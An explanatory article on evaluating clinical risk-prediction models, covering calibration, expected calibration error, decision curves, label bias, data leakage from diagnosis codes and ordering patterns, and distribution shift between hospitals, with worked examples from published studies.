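The calibration slope measures whether the predictions have the right spread. With a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of 0, a predicted risk of 90% corresponds to an actual risk of 75%, and a predicted 10% to an actual 25%, so the predictions are too extreme at both ends. A slope above 1 means the predictions are too close together. ADNEX's slope was 0.93, so its spread was about right, and the main problem was that its predicted risks were too low.

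Whether an outcome is more or less common at a new hospital does not reliably predict whether a model will overestimate or underestimate risk there. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues describe a model for blocked heart arteries that was developed with data from 18 centers, where 31% of patients had the disease. The model overestimated risk in Innsbruck, Austria (calibration intercept −1.04), even though 44% of patients there had the disease. Its predictions were also too extreme (calibration slope 0.63).

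### Why overfitted models are too confident

Overfitting happens when a model is too flexible for the amount of data and learns chance patterns in the training data. Suppose several small groups of patients all have a true risk of 20%. By chance, 8 of the 20 training patients in one group have the outcome, but only 1 of the 20 in another does. A flexible model learns a risk of 40% for the first group and 5% for the second. Among new patients, about 20% of each group have the outcome, so the first prediction is too high and the second is too low.

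An overfitted model's highest predictions come disproportionately from groups that, by chance, had more events in the training data than their true risk would produce, and its lowest from groups that had fewer. These chance differences do not recur in new patients, so observed rates lie closer together than the predictions do, and the calibration slope falls below 1.

A recent thyroid cancer model probably shows that a model can rank patients well at a new hospital even when its predicted risks can't be taken at face value. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees, to predict which patients' cancers would stop responding to radioactive iodine. They trained it on 212 patients, only 32 of whom had the outcome. At a second hospital the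 AUROC was 0.892, close to the 0.896 in the internal test. However, the calibration slope was 0.304 and the ratio of observed to expected outcomes (O:E) was 0.613, when both should be close to 1.

With a calibration slope of 0.304, two patients whose predicted odds differ by a factor of 100 have actual odds that differ by a factor of about 4. The model had given two thirds of its training patients a risk of about 0.3% or less, although 15% of the training patients had the outcome. Overfitting may not be the whole explanation, because a mutation that the model relied on was far more common at the second hospital, and the slope is a rough estimate based on only 18 cases there. Still, 32 cases are very few to fit such a flexible method.

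More data helps. Alabi, Akinpeloye and colleagues (2025), in *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, summarize a study of readmission models that used about 75,000 admissions to 38 Japanese hospitals. The slopes there ranged from 0.88 to 1.05, with logistic regression close to 1 and the tree-based models slightly too confident. (Their review should be read with some care, since it describes a slope of 1.567 in a different model as severe overestimation. A slope above 1 does not mean that.)

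Penalized regression, the method used to build the first Epic sepsis model, also helps because it pulls the predictions closer together. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues warn that penalization cannot make up for a very small dataset, and that it is sometimes more reasonable not to build a model.

### Calibration curves and expected calibration error

A model can have a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 and still be wrong in parts of its range, because errors in one part can offset errors in another. A calibration curve shows these errors by plotting predicted risk on the horizontal axis against observed frequency on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. To draw the curve, researchers either group patients by predicted risk, often into ten groups of equal size, or fit a smooth curve. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues cite a suggested minimum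 of 200 patients with the outcome and 200 without it, which many studies do not have.

Machine-learning papers often reduce the curve to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). The researcher sorts patients into bins by predicted risk and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) · |o_k − p_k|,

where n_k is the number of patients in bin k, o_k is the share of them with the outcome, and p_k is their average predicted risk.

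The measured calibration error depends on the choice of bins. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that binning can hide opposite errors inside one bin. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of 12% and 20 of them have the outcome, while another 100 have a predicted risk of 18% and 10 of them have it. The model ranks the two groups in the wrong order, but in a single bin from 10% to 20%, the average prediction and the observed rate are both 15%, so the error is zero. If the bin is split at 15%, the error is 8 percentage points in each of the two new bins.

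Very small bins cause the reverse problem. If a bin has ten patients, each with a correctly predicted risk of 10%, the observed rate will differ from 10% by about 7 percentage points on average, just by chance. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) describes the ECE as a biased estimate that depends strongly on the number of bins. Alabi and colleagues report that recalibrated models became more useful only when the ECE was 0.03 or lower, but such a limit means little unless every study binned its patients the same way.

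The ECE can also look good because most patients are at low risk and the model is right about them. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) tested models that classify clinical conditions and found a much higher calibration error for the positive class than for the negative class, regardless of the number of bins.

Many medical papers report the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares predicted risks with observed rates in groups of patients and gives a p-value for whether they match. Van Calster and colleagues call the test outdated. A model can pass in a small study because there are too few patients to detect an error, and it can fail in a very large study because of a trivial error. The p-value also doesn't show whether the predicted risks were too high or too low.

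The strictest standard would require correct risks for every possible combination of predictor values. Nobody expects a real model to meet it.

### A predicted 20% that meant 56%

*A clinical-deep learning model for prolonged length of stay* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts before an operation which patients will stay in hospital for more than 12 days. The patients were all having a bulge in the main abdominal artery repaired from the inside. The model combines age, diabetes, two blood values and the diameter of the bulge with two features that a neural network extracts from a CT scan. Its AUROC was 0.971 among the 556 training patients at one hospital in southern China and 0.958 among 232 patients at another.

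At the second hospital, though, the calibration intercept was 1.633 and the slope 0.859. These imply that a predicted risk of 20% corresponded to an actual risk of about 56% or 61%, depending on how Hu and colleagues estimated the intercept. They interpret it as a measure of "calibration-in-the-large", which usually means the slope was held at 1, but their main text does not spell out the method. If they did hold the slope at 1, the intercept multiplies the odds by e^1.633, or about 5.1. That raises the odds for a predicted risk of 20% from 0.25 to 1.28, which is a risk of 56%. If they instead estimated the intercept and slope together, the risk is 61%.

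| Predicted risk | Actual risk, slope held at 1 | Actual risk, slope of 0.859 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 29% |
| 10% | 36% | 44% |
| 20% | 56% | 61% |
| 30% | 69% | 71% |
| 50% | 84% | 84% |

The choice makes little difference to the conclusion, and the small sample matters more. With the slope held at 1, the 95% confidence interval for the intercept (0.905 to 2.361) corresponds to an actual risk of 38% to 73% for patients with a predicted risk of 20%, so even the lower limit is far above the prediction.

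Patients stayed longer at the second hospital, where about 35% stayed more than 12 days, compared with 21% at the first. Hu and colleagues discuss this problem in the body of the article, but in the abstract they report only the "excellent discrimination".

The model's recommended threshold of 30% caught 91.2% of prolonged stays at the first hospital and 73.2% (60 of 82) at the second. Some of the drop may have occurred because the researchers chose the threshold to suit the training patients, but underestimating risk also makes a fixed threshold miss more patients. At the second hospital, the model predicted a 30% risk for patients whose actual risk was nearly 70%. Flagging everyone with an actual risk of at least 30% would have required a threshold of about 8%.

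### What a wrong risk costs

Sensitivity fell at the second hospital, but specificity rose from 93.7% to 97.3%. Judging whether this is better overall requires deciding how many false alarms are acceptable for each additional true case detected.

The threshold already contains an answer. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* defines it as the risk at which a decision maker would be indifferent between acting and not acting. Call the benefit of acting on a true case B and the harm of acting on a false one H. At a threshold t, the expected benefit and harm are equal, so t·B = (1 − t)·H, and H / B = t / (1 − t). A false positive therefore cancels out that fraction of a true positive. This gives the net benefit:

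net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) · t/(1 − t),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients.

In the example of the 200 surgical patients, the hospital reserves a bed when a patient's predicted risk reaches one in three, so t/(1 − t) is 0.5. This means the hospital is willing to reserve two unneeded beds for each one that is needed.

| Strategy | Beds needed and reserved | Beds reserved needlessly | Net benefit |
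|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 60 | 40 | 60/200 − 40/200 × 0.5 = 0.20 |
| Halved model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bed for everyone | 80 | 120 | 80/200 − 120/200 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| A bed for no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The halved model ranks patients as well as the original, but the hospital would do better to reserve a bed for every patient than to use the model.

A miscalibrated model can still be useful. At a threshold of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 women with malignant tumors and 164 with benign ones. Its net benefit was 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9, or 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving all 894 women the more extensive operation. With a false positive weighted at one ninth of a true positive, this gain is equivalent to avoiding about 13 unnecessary extensive operations per 100 women without missing any more cancers.

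Since doctors and patients disagree about the right threshold, researchers usually plot a decision curve, which shows net benefit over a range of thresholds. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest thinking of the vertical axis as "benefit" and the horizontal axis as "preference". A model is worth using if it has the highest benefit over the whole range of preferences that reasonable people hold. A model with a net benefit above zero may still do worse than treating everyone.

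### Does calibration matter if a score only ranks patients?

Hu and colleagues defend their model by arguing that it still sorts patients correctly and is useful for "relative risk stratification". It was useful at the second hospital, where the 30% threshold produced 60 true positives and 4 false positives, for a net benefit of 0.25. Treating every patient as a likely long stay would have given a net benefit of 0.08. A lower threshold might have made the model more useful.

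The argument for relying on a model's ranking alone, without calibration, is strongest when capacity is fixed. If a pharmacist can visit 20 patients a day, the hospital needs to identify the 20 at highest risk, and it makes no difference whether their predicted risk is 15% or 45%. A vendor can also say that its score was never meant as a probability.

A hospital that uses a threshold has to find out what the scores mean for its own patients, as the differing thresholds for the second Epic sepsis model showed. Choosing a threshold from local data solves this problem for one decision at one time, but it doesn't correct the predicted risk itself, so it doesn't help a doctor who sees "20%" on the screen and repeats it to the patient.

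Ranking patients by predicted risk is also safe only if the errors affect all patients alike. Halving every prediction leaves the order unchanged, but halving the predictions for only half the patients can place them below others whose true risk is lower.

### Calibration within patient groups

A model's predicted risks can be correct on average but too low for some groups and too high for others. Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk for each of 100 men and 100 women, and 30 of the men and 10 of the women have the outcome. The O:E ratio is 1, and the point on the calibration curve lies on the diagonal. But at a treatment threshold of 25%, none of the men would be treated, although their actual risk is 30%.

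The remedy is to draw a separate calibration curve for each group that matters, including groups defined by variables that the model does not use as predictors. This is difficult when a group is small. Hu and colleagues had 32 women at their second hospital. The AUROC for them was 0.859, compared with 0.974 for women at the first hospital, but the sample is too small to show whether that difference is real, and a calibration curve would need far more patients.

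There is reason to check whether a model performs equally well across patient groups. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* cites studies in which models for death in intensive care, psychiatric readmission and asthma attacks performed worse among poorer patients. *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* quotes an academic organization that points to studies of SOFA, a score of organ failure, that found errors in predicted deaths among Black and White patients. These errors would be expected to divert resources away from Black patients. This is a survey respondent's summary rather than direct evidence, but it illustrates how a score used only for ranking can do harm.

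### Well calibrated to the wrong label

All of these checks compare predictions with the recorded label, so a model can pass every one and still mislead if the label is a poor measure of the outcome the hospital cares about. For instance, a sepsis model trained on billing codes could be perfectly calibrated to how often a hospital bills for sepsis but misstate how often patients have it.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known case. American health systems used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for programs that gave people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims to predict the cost of a patient's care the next year. Cost seems a reasonable thing to predict, because sick people generally cost more and claims data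 records cost precisely.

Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital. An algorithm automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk for enrollment in a program that provided extra help. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. The algorithm predicted cost accurately, but unequal access to care means that less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

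According to NIHCM's *Research Insights*, the researchers tried several alternative algorithms and offered developers free help to remove this kind of bias. The usual remedy, more data, may not help. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) proves that adding a predictor can make a model better at predicting the stand-in it is trained on but worse at predicting the real outcome.

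Distance from the hospital could have this effect. If people who live far away seek less care, then of two patients with the same medical costs last year, the one who lives farther away was probably sicker, because it took more illness to bring her in that often. She is also likely to cost less next year, because of the distance. A model trained on cost will therefore use her address to lower her score, when it should raise it. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that it is better to leave out a predictor when, among patients who are otherwise alike, it is associated in opposite directions with the stand-in and the real outcome.

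To apply this rule, a developer needs to know something about the real outcome, which is often missing from the data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* describes a more practical method, AEquity, which compares candidate labels. AEquity's developers tested it on 1,024 patients from a claims dataset, comparing total cost, avoidable cost and the number of active chronic conditions. They report that this sample was large enough to identify the least biased label.

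A method like this can only choose among recorded labels. The number of chronic conditions measures illness better than cost does, but it comes largely from diagnosis codes, and patients who rarely see a doctor have fewer of those as well as lower costs.

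## How does the outcome leak into the data a model learns from?

Diagnosis codes cause a different problem when developers use them as predictors. Coders finalize them after discharge, so a model that uses codes from the current stay gets a summary of how the stay went. This is the simplest form of leakage, in which a predictor enters the record after the model has to make its prediction.

### Predicting death from codes alone

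Ramadan and colleagues tested how well these codes alone predict death in hospital. They used 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, the Boston database, of which 8,417 (2.0%) ended in death. They trained three kinds of model on only the diagnosis codes from the same stay, without vital signs, laboratory values or drugs. On the test stays, the AUROC was 0.976 for logistic regression, 0.971 for a random forest and 0.973 for boosted trees, the general method behind the second Epic sepsis model. Published models that also used the rest of the record had performed worse.

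The most influential codes explain these results. In a logistic regression, a code's odds ratio is the factor by which it multiplies the predicted odds of death when the other codes stay the same. The odds ratio was 220 for cardiac arrest, 113 for brain death and 98 for an encounter for palliative care. An odds ratio of 220 raises a 2% risk to about 82%. The two tree-based models relied heavily on the codes for palliative care and for a "do not resuscitate" order. Brain death is a form of death, and doctors often turn to palliative care once they expect the patient to die, so a warning based on either comes too late to be useful.

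A developer who deleted obvious leaks, such as the code for brain death, would probably have kept the code for a superficial injury to the cornea, which was the 17th most important in the boosted trees. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such a minor injury mainly when the patient is otherwise stable, which would make the code a sign of survival.

### How common is the mistake?

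Ramadan and colleagues also searched for published models built on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, MIMIC-III. Thousands of studies have used these databases, partly because researchers anywhere can apply for access. For each database, the team selected the 50 prediction studies with the most citations per year from the search results. Of these 100 studies, 92 predicted something that happens during the same stay, such as death in the hospital, and 37 of the 92 (40%) used diagnosis codes as predictors. The documentation of both databases warns against doing this. MIMIC provides only the final set of codes, with no times and no log of changes, so researchers can't tell which codes staff could have known on the first day.

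The 37 published results may still have value. Ramadan and colleagues did not rerun any of the models without the codes, so nobody knows how much each AUROC would fall. A model that uses a single code for diabetes alongside forty vital signs and laboratory values may lose almost nothing, because doctors usually know about a patient's diabetes when she arrives.

Leakage doesn't account for all of the 0.97 AUROC, because doctors know some of the diagnoses early. Some patients come to the hospital after a cardiac arrest at home, and a scan can show bleeding in the brain within about the first hour. The study has no comparison model restricted to diagnoses that doctors had already made by a given time, and MIMIC's codes don't allow one. The experiment does show that codes from the same stay are enough to produce an excellent AUROC without giving useful warning.

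The 40% figure applies only to highly cited studies of two databases. Ramadan and colleagues suspect that the problem is at least as common in studies of hospitals' private data, which outsiders can't inspect, but they acknowledge having no evidence for this.

### Predictors that are consequences of the outcome

A predictor can leak the outcome even if its timestamp is correct and precedes the outcome. For example, the first Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they already suspect an infection.

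Clinical notes have the same problem. *From Sentiment to Signal*, an article on models that analyze the language of intensive care notes, describes a researcher who labels notes written close to discharge as positive and notes written close to death as negative. The notes written close to death mention family meetings, limits on treatment and comfort care. A model trained on these notes can appear very accurate because it detects a decision that the staff and family have already made. The article recommends repeating the analysis without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay, but acknowledges that in stays that end in death, those hours may contain much of what the researcher hoped to find.

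### Errors in splitting the data

Testing a model on held-out data works only if that data is independent of the training data. The 180,640 patients in Ramadan and colleagues' study had an average of about 2.3 hospital stays each. If a developer randomly assigns 70% of stays to training, and a patient with three stays has one in the test data, there is a 91% chance that at least one of the other two is in the training data. A flexible model can then match the patient's stays by an unusual combination of age, insurance and chronic illnesses, and predict the outcome recorded in the training data.

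The effect of having the same patient in both the training and test data depends on the outcome. Someone who has had four long stays will probably have a fifth, so a length-of-stay model trained on some of her stays and tested on another will look better than it would on new patients. A model that predicts death can look worse, because a patient whose fatal stay is in the training data must have survived the stay in the test data. The worst case is a model that makes a prediction every 15 minutes. If the developer splits individual predictions at random, the 2:00 p.m. record may go into training and the nearly identical 2:15 p.m. record into testing, with the same label.

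Information from the test patients can also leak into the model if the developer prepares the data before splitting it. Choosing variables is the most dangerous step. Suppose a developer has 100 patients, half of whom returned to the hospital within a month, and 1,000 yes-or-no predictors that are just coin flips. A typical predictor will match the outcome in about 50 patients, but the best of the 1,000 will match it in about 66. If the developer picks that predictor using all 100 patients and then splits them in half, it will match the outcome in about 33 of the 50 test patients, for an apparent accuracy of 66%. If the developer splits the patients first and chooses using only the training half, the best predictor will match about 36 of the 50 training patients but only about 25 of the 50 test patients, which correctly shows that it is useless.

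Filling in missing values (imputation) can leak information from later in the same patient's stay. Suppose a patient's lactate is 1.5 at 6:00 a.m. and 5.5 at 2:00 p.m. A program that draws a straight line between the two will enter 3.5 for 10:00 a.m., when the ward had only the 1.5. Scaling, which puts predictors on a common range, does a lot of harm if the program divides each value by the patient's highest value of the whole stay, because the result shows whether a higher value is still to come. Using averages from a large dataset does little harm, even if the dataset includes the test patients.

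### Patients chosen by what happened later

A developer can also introduce leakage when choosing which patients and which part of each stay to include. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes a common version in sepsis research. Septic patients' records run from admission to the onset of sepsis, while other patients' records run to discharge because they have no onset.

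In Kamran and colleagues' Michigan data, records cut in this way would typically end after about 5 hours for septic patients and 86 hours for the others, so a model could separate the two groups quite well using only the number of hours since admission. It could also treat events that usually happen near discharge, such as taking a patient off a ventilator, as evidence against sepsis. Hours since admission can't distinguish between patients on the ward who are at the same point in their stays, so the developer has to compare septic patients with others at the same point.

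Requiring a minimum amount of data per patient is another way to select patients by what happens to them later. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 anesthesia patients. Severely ill patients, in class 4 of the anesthetists' risk scale, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as patients in the healthiest class, and nearly seven times as many days with medication orders. A rule such as "at least five days of laboratory results" therefore removes mostly healthy people, along with anyone who died on the second day. A hospital can't apply that rule to a patient who has just arrived.

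Some exclusions of this kind are reasonable. A model that runs at the end of the first day can leave out patients who have already gone home, because the hospital knows by then who is still there.

### Why a second hospital may not reveal the leak

Testing on new patients, the usual protection against a misleading result, often fails to detect leakage. Ramadan and colleagues tested on stays from later dates and different patients than the training stays, and the AUROC was still about 0.97. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) criticized a model that predicted new cases of high blood pressure for leakage, even though its developers had validated it on data from the following year.

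Testing a model at another hospital doesn't expose leakage if that hospital creates its records in the same way. Coders there also assign codes after discharge, and a code for brain death still identifies patients who died. At least three of the 37 studies that used same-stay codes mention external validation or additional databases in their titles, according to Ramadan and colleagues' reference list. These studies cover patients with hip fractures, with a severe complication of diabetes, and with blood clots or cancer. The titles don't show how much the codes contributed, but a good external result for such a model would not rule out leakage.

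An external test catches leaks that depend on local circumstances. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* gives the example of researchers who collect most of their positive cases from one source and most of their negative cases from another, then number the patients source by source. A model can learn to predict disease from low patient numbers. At another hospital, patient numbers are unrelated to disease, so the AUROC should fall sharply. By contrast, the link between brain death and dying is the same everywhere, while the link between a given laboratory value and dying varies with the patients and their treatment. A model with a leak like this may therefore pass an external test more easily than a model without leakage.

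### What the ordering of a test reveals

It is harder to say whether a predictor counts as leakage when it reflects what a doctor was thinking. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, showed how much information the record contains about doctors' thinking. They tried to predict three-year survival for 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in 2005 and 2006. For each of 272 laboratory tests, they first ignored the result and looked only at whether the patient had had the test. After adjustment for age, sex and race, having had the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%). Patients who had had the test usually had a higher risk of death. The exceptions included cholesterol and other tests that doctors order at routine checkups.

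They then compared each test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of the 174 tests where either helped (68%). The white blood cell count, which rises with infection, is a good example:

| White blood cell count | Alive three years later |
|---|---|
| Normal, tested at 4 a.m. | 85.4% |
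| Abnormally low, tested at 4 p.m. | 93.0% |
| Abnormally high, tested at 4 p.m. | 91.4% |
| Normal, less than a day after the previous test | 78.9% |
| Abnormally high, at least a year after the previous test | 95.3% |

Healthy people rarely have blood tests at 4 a.m., and doctors rarely repeat a test within a day unless they are worried. Part of the difference is that patients tested at night are more likely to be inpatients, while many of those tested in the afternoon are outpatients. Separating inpatients from outpatients explained some, but not all, of the effect of the hour. Agniel and colleagues deliberately used very simple models, so their figures don't show that the timing of a test would still predict better than its result in a model with the whole record. They found a similar pattern when they predicted readmission within 30 days, which is closer to what hospitals want to know.

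Researchers can easily mistake patterns caused by staff habits for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of intensive care patients that came at least partly from staff testing sicker patients more often.

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, took the idea further with 42.9 million stays at 973 American hospitals. Their model used age and other basic facts, along with the list of items the hospital charged for on the first day. One heart attack patient's list has two troponin tests, which detect damage to the heart muscle, as well as aspirin and heparin. It doesn't contain a single test result. The researchers compared their model's AUROCs with the best published ones from a study that used full records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results:

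| Outcome | First-day charges | Full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that many models may be "looking over" clinicians' shoulders, turning suspicions that doctors already have into a number. The comparison is rough, because the full-record study covered different patients at only two hospitals. Basic facts about the patient and the provider also accounted for most of the accuracy on all three outcomes, and facts such as a patient's age don't reflect a doctor's suspicions. Still, the results give a useful standard, because a model meant to guide doctors should clearly outperform one that only has a list of what they did.

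### When is an order a legitimate predictor?

An order placed before the prediction time is also available to the live model, so using it doesn't break the usual rule against using future information. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023) argues that this "no time machine" rule is too crude and that developers should also consider the "cadence, perspective, and applicability" of the predictions.

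The same predictor can be useful to one person and useless to another. A manager who wants to know how many intensive care beds the hospital will need tomorrow can't speak to every doctor, but can learn from a 4 a.m. blood culture that a doctor is worried about a patient. The doctor who ordered the culture already knows this, so they learn nothing from a sepsis alert that the culture sets off.

Such an alert can even mislead the doctor. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues describe a doctor who orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition. The result is normal and she rules the condition out, but the model still predicts a high risk because she ordered the test. She may then do further tests to find out why the predicted risk is still high.

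The opposite error, in which a model misses a sick patient, is probably more dangerous. Prasad, Aydemir and colleagues point out in *Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* that many early warning algorithms depend on tests that doctors order only when they suspect illness. For example, doctors who don't suspect sepsis don't measure lactate. A model that fills in a normal value for the missing result may then classify a patient as low risk when the doctors have also missed the sepsis and the hospital would want a warning.

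Filling in missing laboratory values doesn't necessarily remove information about who was tested. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a model whose developers estimated all the missing values, found that this information was still partly accessible, and ran separate analyses to measure its contribution. Any developer can do something similar by training a second model only on which tests were done and when. If the full model is hardly better, it has learned mostly from doctors' decisions about whom to test and when.

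Ordering habits also vary between hospitals and change over the years. Agniel and colleagues say a model built on them might work only where its developers trained it, and would need regular updates.

### How to find and prevent leakage

Most of these mistakes are avoidable if the developer works in the right order.

1. Fix the prediction time before touching the data, and use the same rule for patients with and without the outcome. The developer should also state the prediction gap, which is the time between the prediction and the earliest outcome that counts. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* treats an explicit starting time and gap as a consistent sign of a good study.

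2. Rebuild each record as it stood at that time. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the EHR stored each item. If a nurse draws blood at 7:40 and the result arrives at 8:25, a prediction at 8:00 may use the order but not the result. *Continuous imputation of blood gas and metabolic panel laboratory values* describes a stricter version for models that estimate a patient's current blood values. Its developers withheld all results of those tests from the current hour and the hour before, since the latest ones might not be back yet. They also left out risk scores that had the target value built into them.

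3. Find out when staff fill in each field. Names can be misleading. American hospital records have a "present on admission" flag for each diagnosis, which looks like a safe way to pick out early ones. But coders add the flag after they have assigned the codes. A woman's appendicitis may be marked as present on admission even though all anyone knew when she arrived was that her abdomen hurt. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers to go through the fields with clinicians and data staff, and to publish a short statement of when each type of variable becomes available.

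4. Use diagnosis codes only from earlier stays, or take diagnoses from a problem list with times attached. Even old codes need checking, because hospitals sometimes revise them in disputes with insurers. They may also not exist yet. Where hospitals have weeks to submit their codes, as in Alberta, a patient who returns after a week may have none from her first stay.

5. Split the data by patient and by date, and do it before filling gaps, scaling or choosing variables. The developer should calculate any averages from the training set and apply them unchanged to the test set.

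6. Inspect the most important predictors with a clinician, asking of each one how it could be known so early. An unexpectedly high AUROC is a reason to look harder. The developer should then remove doubtful predictors and retrain. For sepsis, this means checking how the model does without antibiotics, and whether it still works before treatment starts, as the first Epic model did not. Inspection alone is not enough, because a leak can be spread over many minor predictors like the corneal injury.

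7. Compare retrospective scores with live ones. While the model runs silently, the hospital saves every score. Some weeks later, the developer extracts the same patients from the research database and calculates their scores again for the same times. If a patient scored 12 live at 8:00 and scores 31 in the reconstruction, some input must have changed or arrived in between, and the developer can trace which one. This check catches late laboratory results and diagnosis codes, because a live system can't use data that doesn't exist yet. It doesn't catch an antibiotic order that a doctor placed at 7:50, which is present in both versions, so the developer still has to test the model on scores from before treatment.

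## Why does a model that works in one hospital do worse in another?

A model with no leakage can still fail at a second hospital, because the patients, the staff and the records there are different. Call a patient's predictors x and the outcome y. P(x) is the mix of predictor values among a hospital's patients, and P(y) is how common the outcome is. P(y|x) is the risk for patients with a given set of predictor values, which is what a model tries to estimate. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, describe four basic kinds of distribution shift:

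- **Covariate shift:** P(x) changes but P(y|x) does not. The second hospital has older patients, but an 80-year-old with given blood results has the same risk in both places.
- **Label shift:** P(y) changes but P(x|y) does not. Sepsis is rarer at the second hospital, but its septic patients look like those at the first, and so do its other patients.
- **Concept shift:** P(y|x) changes but P(x) does not. The second hospital treats similar patients differently, so more of them survive.
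- **Measurement shift:** P(x|y) changes but P(y) does not. The same illness produces different data, for instance because the hospitals use different equipment or codes. (Butler and colleagues call this "anti-causal features shift".)

In practice, they say, several of these usually happen at once.

### Why the remedy depends on the cause

Butler and colleagues begin with a fictional sepsis model that works at the hospital where researchers built it but fails at another, which uses different monitors. Investigators notice that the predictors are distributed differently at the second hospital and attribute this to the patients. They try importance weighting, which gives more weight to the training patients who most resemble the new hospital's. This hardly helps, because the difference comes from the monitors.

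Suppose the new hospital's monitors read ten beats per minute too high. The average heart rate there is 95 instead of 85, just as it would be if the patients were sicker. Importance weighting makes the model learn more from training patients with a fast pulse, but the model still treats a reading of 110 as a pulse of 110 when the true pulse is 100. Subtracting ten from every reading fixes this, but it would introduce an error if the monitors were right and the patients were sicker. Nobody can tell the two cases apart from the heart rates alone. Someone has to know whether the monitors read high, or test both hospitals' monitors on the same patient.

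Admission policy can also change P(y|x), even if the biology is the same everywhere. Butler and colleagues describe a model that predicts readmission for heart failure and uses severe asthma as a predictor. Suppose that 10% of people have severe heart failure, 10% have severe asthma, and the two are unrelated. Of 1,000 people, 10 have both, 90 have only heart failure and 90 have only asthma. A strict hospital admits only those 190. Among its patients with asthma, 10% have severe heart failure, but all of its patients without asthma do, since they would not have been admitted otherwise. A model trained there learns to associate asthma with a lower risk of heart failure, an association that doesn't hold at a hospital that admits people more freely.

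One remedy is to leave asthma out of the model. Another is to weight each training patient by 1 divided by the probability of admission, so that the kinds of people the hospital rarely admits count for more. Weighting requires data on people who were not admitted, which hospitals often lack. It can't work in the extreme example above, because the hospital has no patients with neither disease.

### Correcting for a different outcome rate

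Label shift is the easiest kind to correct. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a patient has the outcome are

P(y=1|x) / P(y=0|x) = [P(x|y=1) / P(x|y=0)] × [P(y=1) / P(y=0)].

The first bracket is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often patients with and without the outcome have these predictor values. The second is the hospital's base odds. If P(x|y) is the same at both hospitals, so is the likelihood ratio, and therefore

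new odds = old odds × (base odds at the new hospital / base odds at the old one).

Wong and colleagues tested Epic's second sepsis model in four health systems and found sepsis in 7.1% of encounters in Oregon and 2.2% in Cleveland, before exclusions. The odds of sepsis were therefore 0.071 / 0.929 = 0.0764 in Oregon and 0.022 / 0.978 = 0.0225 in Cleveland, which is 0.294 times as high. If a model is well calibrated in Oregon, a patient there with a predicted risk of 10% has odds of 0.111. If the hospitals differ only in how common sepsis is, multiplying by that ratio gives a similar patient in Cleveland odds of 0.0327, or a risk of about 3%. In the same way, a predicted risk of 50% corresponds to a risk of 23% in Cleveland.

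The correction adds the same amount (here ln 0.294, or −1.22) to every patient's log odds, so it changes the intercept but not the ranking of patients. A pure label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, because the AUROC depends only on how scores are distributed among patients with the outcome and among patients without it. If a model's AUROC differs clearly between two hospitals, something other than the outcome rate must differ.

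The assumption about P(x|y) is strong and probably fails for Oregon and Cleveland. Among encounters without sepsis, the median length of stay was 1.0 day in Oregon and 0.2 days in Cleveland, where many more people evidently came to the emergency department and went home. Patients without sepsis were therefore healthier on average in Cleveland. Fever and confusion would be less common among them, so the true risk for a patient with both is probably higher than 3%.

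The correction is also wrong if the outcome is rarer because of a covariate shift. Suppose half of the first hospital's patients are over 70, with a 12% risk, and the other half have a 2% risk, for an overall rate of 7%. At the second hospital, each age group has the same risk as at the first, but only 5% of patients are over 70, so the overall rate is 2.5%. A model that uses age already predicts both groups' risks correctly. Correcting it for the lower overall rate would wrongly cut the older patients' predicted risk from 12% to about 4%.

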